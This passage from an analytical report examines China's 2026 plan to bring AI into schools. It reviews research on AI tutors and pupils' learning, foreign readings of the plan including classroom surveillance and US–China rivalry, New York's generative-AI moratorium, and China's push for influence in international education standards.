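A sample of 8,500 pupils is already large enough for most purposes. If the sample is random, a percentage is usually accurate to within about one point, compared with about 0.2 points for a sample of 320,000. But a larger sample doesn't help if pupils misremember how often they use AI or don't want to admit that it does their homework. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that surveys based on students' own reports show little change in how they learn.

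A questionnaire can show which pupils use AI and what they say they use it for. To find out what happens to their learning, researchers need exam results from before and after, as in the county study.

### AI tutors that withhold answers

The plan's study companions could avoid some of the harm if they made pupils do the work. Bastani and colleagues tested this in the Turkish trial mentioned earlier by trying a restricted tutor, with hints prepared by teachers, alongside the chatbot that gave direct answers. Human-AI Coevolution's *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* reports that the restricted tutor almost eliminated the harm to later exam scores seen with the chatbot.

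But pupils who used the restricted tutor did no better in the exam than classmates who had practised without AI, even though their practice scores had been 127% higher. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot had practice scores 48% higher than those classmates. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores alone would have overestimated its benefit.

The neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath told Rogelberg that this problem is old. He said the psychologists Sidney Pressey and B.F. Skinner gave up on their teaching machines in the 20th century because children who did well on the machines could not do the same work without them.

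The AI tutor in the Harvard physics trial mentioned earlier improved learning. Kestin and colleagues built it around established teaching principles, and the students were highly motivated. Strömberg and colleagues argue that the trial's result is consistent with their own, because a good tool can help motivated students even if most teenagers choose to copy answers.

Newer studies also have mixed results. In the trial at 19 American universities, AI that lecturers had helped design improved students' learning. But according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*, people who learned new programming skills with AI in a trial by the AI company Anthropic scored 17% lower on a later test. They also saved no meaningful amount of time. Those who used AI to understand the task did not show the same loss as those who copied its answers.

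Researchers at UMass Amherst allowed AI in one university class but not in another and found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. The students allowed to use AI spent less time on homework and exam preparation. With only one class in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in results.

### Few studies that test cause and effect

By November 2026, Stanford University researchers who collect papers on AI in education had found only 52 that could test cause and effect (Stanford SCALE, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, 2026). Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

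The number is growing fast. The previous review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), published in March, found only 20 among more than 800 papers. It also found that many studies involved adults or a single short session and measured only immediate results. That is a serious weakness if the county study is right, because its pupils' losses took six months to develop fully in monthly exams and two years in entrance exams.

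Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, reports that AI can save teachers time and help them give better feedback, but that gains in students' learning are harder to find.

Combining more studies does not make the evidence more reliable if the studies are poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each combined earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, but the audit found serious flaws that journal reviewers had missed. Officials who want to show that AI improves learning can therefore cite many favourable papers.

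### Getting pupils to do the work

Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling pupils what they lose by outsourcing homework to AI, giving closed-book exams more weight, and having parents and teachers monitor homework time instead of scores. Giving closed-book exams more weight would help less in China than elsewhere, because the county's pupils already faced two such exams that decide much of their future, and most AI users still outsourced their homework. Monitoring homework time would work only until pupils learned to leave an assignment open after copying the answers.

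Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) recommends in-class writing, oral checks and discussing drafts face to face. These are harder to evade, but a Chinese teacher with 50 to 60 pupils in a class can't question each of them every week. A teacher who questioned five pupils a day for two minutes each would use ten minutes of lesson time a day and reach the whole class in about two and a half weeks.

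A better AI tutor alone may not change much. Strömberg and colleagues note that AI tutoring tools were already free or cheap in China, and that most pupils still preferred chatbots that gave quick answers.

Schools could test whether supervision makes the difference. They could pick half their classes at random to do homework with a restricted tutor in a supervised room after lessons, while the others did it at home as usual. A third group working in the same room with pencil and paper would show whether any gain came from the tutor or from having an adult there. Schools would need to compare closed-book exam results after at least six months, since homework scores would probably look best for the pupils at home.

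## How the plan is read outside China

Foreign commentators make four main claims about China's policy: that coordination has put the country ahead, that the rollout is uneven and its aims unclear, that schools will watch and steer pupils more closely, and that AI teaching is part of the rivalry with the United States. Many make several of them. Some wrote before April 2026, so they were judging earlier Chinese policies on AI in schools rather than the action plan.

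### The Reuters investigation

The most detailed foreign account is the Reuters investigation of November 2026, *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Over several weeks, Reuters visited schools, interviewed more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, and reviewed more than 100 academic papers and government procurement records. The investigation describes a "sweeping but uneven effort" to raise a generation of innovators, with little agreement on what AI literacy means or how to teach and measure it.

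The procurement records are probably the most reliable part of this evidence, because officials write them to buy equipment rather than for publicity. The provincial plans show what officials intend, but not what happens in lessons. A dozen or so interviews can't represent almost 200 million pupils, and Reuters calls its access to Beijing New Talent Academy rare. The education ministry did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

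### Ahead through coordination

Reuters also makes the best case that China is ahead. It found "a degree of official coordination unseen elsewhere" in the provincial plans and concludes that China's push far outpaces efforts in the West. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* names China and the United Arab Emirates as the two countries that made significant progress in teaching pupils about AI in 2025. Bringing AI tools into classrooms was more common that year than teaching about AI.

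The AI Index counts China among the countries that "mandated" AI education, but its evidence comes from Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou. The United Arab Emirates, which made AI compulsory in every grade nationwide, is a better example of a national mandate. Coordination in policy documents is also little evidence of what pupils learn.

Fortune (2025) suggested that China could win the AI race "starting in the classroom", citing a score of about 552 for Chinese 15-year-olds in the 2022 PISA maths test, against 465 for Americans. But 552 was the score for Macao, a rich city with its own school system, and mainland China has no published results for that year. Beijing's AI lessons had only just begun when the article appeared, so they can't explain those scores.

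### Uneven, with unclear aims

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the fullest argument for this view shortly before the action plan came out. The article is about the ministry's 2025 white paper, which provides no money and does not define success. ChinaTalk notes that local governments bear about 85% of public spending on education, so poor counties have the least to spend on AI subscriptions and repairs. One school in Gansu reportedly spent two-thirds of its budget on internet fees. Without a definition of success, officials can also wait until a project ends and then choose the measure that makes it look best.

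The action plan does not remove either problem, since it sets no budget and almost no measurable targets. Spending already differs enormously between places. ChinaTalk calculates that a contract between the city of Bengbu, in Anhui, and iFlytek, covering 875 schools, costs about 800 yuan per pupil per year. For 400,000 pupils, that is 320 million yuan a year (roughly $45 million), more than the $31 million that Reuters found for the whole country. The contract covers more than AI and may predate the year Reuters studied, but most counties could not afford a similar one.

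ChinaTalk also doubts that AI will improve rural pupils' chances of going to university, even if it improves their lessons. Universities admit candidates largely by rank, and city pupils have better AI tools too. In 2025, 85% of gaokao candidates in Shanghai won places at four-year universities, compared with 32% in Anhui. This is a good argument about admissions, but pupils can gain from learning more even if their rank stays the same. China's satellite lectures, for example, seem to have raised rural pupils' later earnings.

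The main weakness of ChinaTalk's account is its lack of recent evidence from rural classrooms. Every academic ChinaTalk interviewed said fieldwork in rural schools had become very hard, and the only teacher willing to talk works at a prestigious international school. Critics also tend to overlook that some of the unevenness is deliberate, because the five bodies told localities to adapt the plan to their circumstances. Differences in the plan's first year do not show that it will fail by 2030.

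The effects on pupils are also disputed. *China's AI education push* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the national survey of more than 320,000 pupils, those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity than those who used it less. Stan notes that this does not show that AI caused the difference, since pupils who already struggle may turn to AI more often.

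### Surveillance and political control

CSET opened its July 2026 translation of the Chinese Ministry of Education's plan with a two-sentence summary. The summary mentions the planning of schools and degree subjects, AI agents for research, and "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance of teachers and students". It omits AI lessons and teacher training, although the plan has separate measures for both.

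CSET interprets the plan's monitoring as "surveillance". The five bodies present it as a way to help teachers, tailor lessons and keep campuses safe. CSET's interpretation is reasonable, because the same camera can serve those purposes and surveillance too. But someone who read only the summary would think surveillance takes up far more of the plan than it does.

ChinaTalk opens its analysis by stating that pilot schools already monitor pupils' facial expressions during lectures. Its example, a primary school in Chengdu, comes from a white paper by Alibaba's cloud business, which sells to schools. ChinaTalk says in a footnote that it could find no other source to confirm the example. It also suspects that another Alibaba example, the psychological screening of more than 800 pupils at a Wuhan primary school, was partly a publicity stunt by the university that owns the equipment. ChinaTalk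 concludes more cautiously that the hardware for total surveillance is not yet in place, but finds it telling that such monitoring is held up as a goal.

Tender documents and a leaked screenshot indicate that Nanjing University spent 31 million yuan on a system for 113 classrooms and lecture halls, according to China Digital Times, a US-based site that translates Chinese online debates. The system can reportedly detect faces, track posture and flag "sensitive words" in discussions. The screenshot shows 95 of 159 expected students present and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63%, or 88 of the 95. The Chinese blogger Ye Kefei called it absurd to treat this rate as a measure of attention.

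Ye's criticism also shows that concern about surveillance is not just a foreign prejudice. But the university installed its system without any known order from the five bodies, and the plan does not mention sensitive words. The clearest evidence of political control in the plan is its call for AI models for political education and for "value alignment" in education models generally, neither of which CSET's summary mentions.

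### Rivalry over talent

Reuters writes that China sees AI as central to its economic future and its technological rivalry with the United States, and hopes that early exposure to it will lead to breakthroughs at home. The Star's *China pushes all school levels to teach AI in Xi’s tech drive* (2026) similarly links the State Council's June education plan to China's effort to gain an edge in frontier technologies. It adds that Beijing wants domestic companies that can counter Western export controls on advanced hardware.

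Some coverage goes further than the plan's text. ForkLog's *China Unveils AI Integration Plan for Education* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, says the plan's drafters called it a direct response to "fierce global competition". Officials may have said this elsewhere, but the plan names no rival country. ForkLog also writes that the central budget will pay for the plan, whereas the five bodies want universities, companies and society to contribute.

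School lessons will affect this rivalry only slowly. Michigan Public's *In China, AI is no longer optional for some kids* (2026) describes Li Zichen, an 11-year-old fifth grader, demonstrating a programmable robot at a Beijing primary school. Li would normally finish a bachelor's degree in 2037. The plan's measures for universities could matter much sooner, and so could American visa policy. According to Stanford HAI, 67% of 2024 US master's graduates in AI software fields were not US residents. Stanford HAI expects their number to fall because the US government is revoking student visas and discouraging foreign students.

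ChinaTalk thinks the Party cares about rural schools mainly because improving education is popular, so rivalry is also a poor explanation for the rural measures. In a survey of 1,800 rural mothers, more than 95% wanted their child to go to college. The anthropologist Andrew Kipnis told ChinaTalk that education reform is "a way of keeping people happy", because families with some hope of a university place feel they have a stake in the system.

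### How American policy differs

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI education. It set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and directed federal agencies to prioritise AI in grants and teacher training. The order came soon after one of China's earlier announcements. Future of Being Human's *US and China Vie for AI Leadership in K-12 Education* finds that the two share an economic motive but differ in aims and methods.

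However, American states make most education policy, and they mostly advise schools instead of instructing them. Thirty had issued guidance on AI in education by January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. *States and AI* (2026), by CRPE, a research centre on public education, looked at 20 states and found guidance in 16, none of it binding. CRPE's *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026) calls the states' approaches "largely ad hoc and fragmented". Non-binding guidance is easier to change, though, and North Carolina updated its guidance 20 times in two years.

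The contrast between China and the United States is real, but smaller than Reuters suggests. Citing the AI Index, Reuters reports that the United States lacks dedicated funding and state-level standards for teachers. The AI Index reports in one passage that there are no state-level standards or funding for training teachers in AI, but in another it counts five states that have set aside money for it. Six states also have computer science standards with substantial AI content.

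In September 2026 the two largest American school districts moved to restrict pupils' use of generative AI. New York announced a one-year moratorium for preschool through eighth grade, covering nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the city's total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) attributes both decisions to parents' concerns about technology in schools.

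At first sight, New York and China are moving in opposite directions. But China also restricts young pupils:

| | China's national rules | New York City, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary pupils | May not use open-ended generators on their own, but teachers may use them in class | May not use generative AI |
| Grades 7 and 8 | May explore the logic of AI-generated content to a moderate extent | May not use generative AI |
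| Senior high pupils | May do exploratory learning with AI | Restricted access, plus lessons on AI's risks twice a year |
| Companion chatbots | Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to under-18s | Banned in every grade |

The information on New York's high schools comes from 6sqft's *NYC announces one-year ban on generative AI for public school students* (2026), and Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) reports the ban on companion chatbots.

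The two systems therefore agree that a nine-year-old should not be alone with a chatbot at school, but they differ on supervised use. The Shenyang pupils who generated pictures of Zhuge Liang with their teacher would have broken New York's rule. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that the restrictions apply only to generative AI. The Beijing fifth-graders who watched software sort their facial expressions were using a different kind of AI, so the moratorium would not rule out their lesson, though privacy rules might.

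The larger difference is that China wants every pupil to study AI by 2030, while New York wants to wait for better evidence. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that the only studies he had seen showing benefits for elementary and middle school pupils came from companies that stand to profit. He also compared AI to cooking, which a six-year-old is too young to do safely but a 16-year-old can learn. His caution is understandable because there are few good trials, but a moratorium will produce better evidence only if researchers compare pupils with and without AI.

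Both approaches are also hard to enforce. Klein doubts that American districts can block generative AI when companies are building it into so many everyday tools. A rule on what pupils use at school does little to stop them from having AI do their homework on a phone at home.

### China's own case abroad

Chinese officials present AI in education as an area for cooperation. In measure 15 of the plan, the five bodies promise to keep holding three international conferences, on digital education, online courses and AI in education, and to strengthen the alliances around them. They want to share AI courses, education models and AI agents in several languages. They also want China to be deeply involved in writing international rules and standards for AI education, through UNESCO and other organisations.

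The State Council's June plan is more openly ambitious. *China's 15th FYP to boost global education influence* (Zou, 2026) reports that the plan calls for China to share its own standards for AI education and strengthen its leading role in digital education through UNESCO, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Shared standards can help poorer countries that have no curriculum of their own, but they can also favour Chinese companies, whose products will probably be the first to meet them.

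China already has a strong position in UNESCO. In 2023 UNESCO's executive board adopted a decision on setting up an institute for science and mathematics education in Shanghai, and several members thanked China for its support, according to Kazinform's *UNESCO Executive Board adopts decision concerning establishment of Category I Institute*, which relies on Xinhua. In spring 2026 UNESCO's director-general put Chen Qun, a Chinese physicist, in charge of its education work, as ICHEI's *Professor Qun Chen appointed as UNESCO Assistant Director-General for Education* (2026) reported. Chen was a deputy mayor of Shanghai from 2017 to 2023, according to APEL, the Portuguese publishers' association. UNESCO officials are supposed to act independently of their governments, so the appointment does not show that UNESCO will adopt Chinese standards. The United States, which announced in 2025 that it would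 leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, will have less influence there.

In August 2026, officials and academics from many countries met in Beijing for the Global Smart Education Conference. Xinhua said China's large-scale experiments had put the country "miles ahead of most peers", but gave no figures for any other country. The conference launched a Global Smart School Initiative, which will assess, advise and certify schools around the world. It starts with examples from schools in six countries, including China, Kenya and Singapore. Certification could give China influence if many schools want it, but the involvement of a few model schools does not show that their governments support the initiative.

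Other governments have shown interest in China's work on AI, but none seems to have announced that it will copy the action plan. In a 2025 briefing, the Australian Department of Education described China's aim of using its education system to speed up its progress in AI, and set out the policies in detail. Vietnam and Malaysia agreed to explore cooperation on AI in joint statements with China, according to China Policy's *AI in education*, but such statements do not commit them to using Chinese courses or classroom tools.

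Tonga's education minister, Mo'ale 'Otunuku, gave the most pointed response at the Beijing conference. He warned that AI must not be only for the privileged, and urged countries to develop their own systems that respect indigenous languages and traditional knowledge. Tonga has about 100,000 people and is unlikely to build a large model from scratch. It could adapt a free Chinese model such as Qwen by training it on Tongan texts, but would have to check the model's answers on history and politics as well as its grammar.
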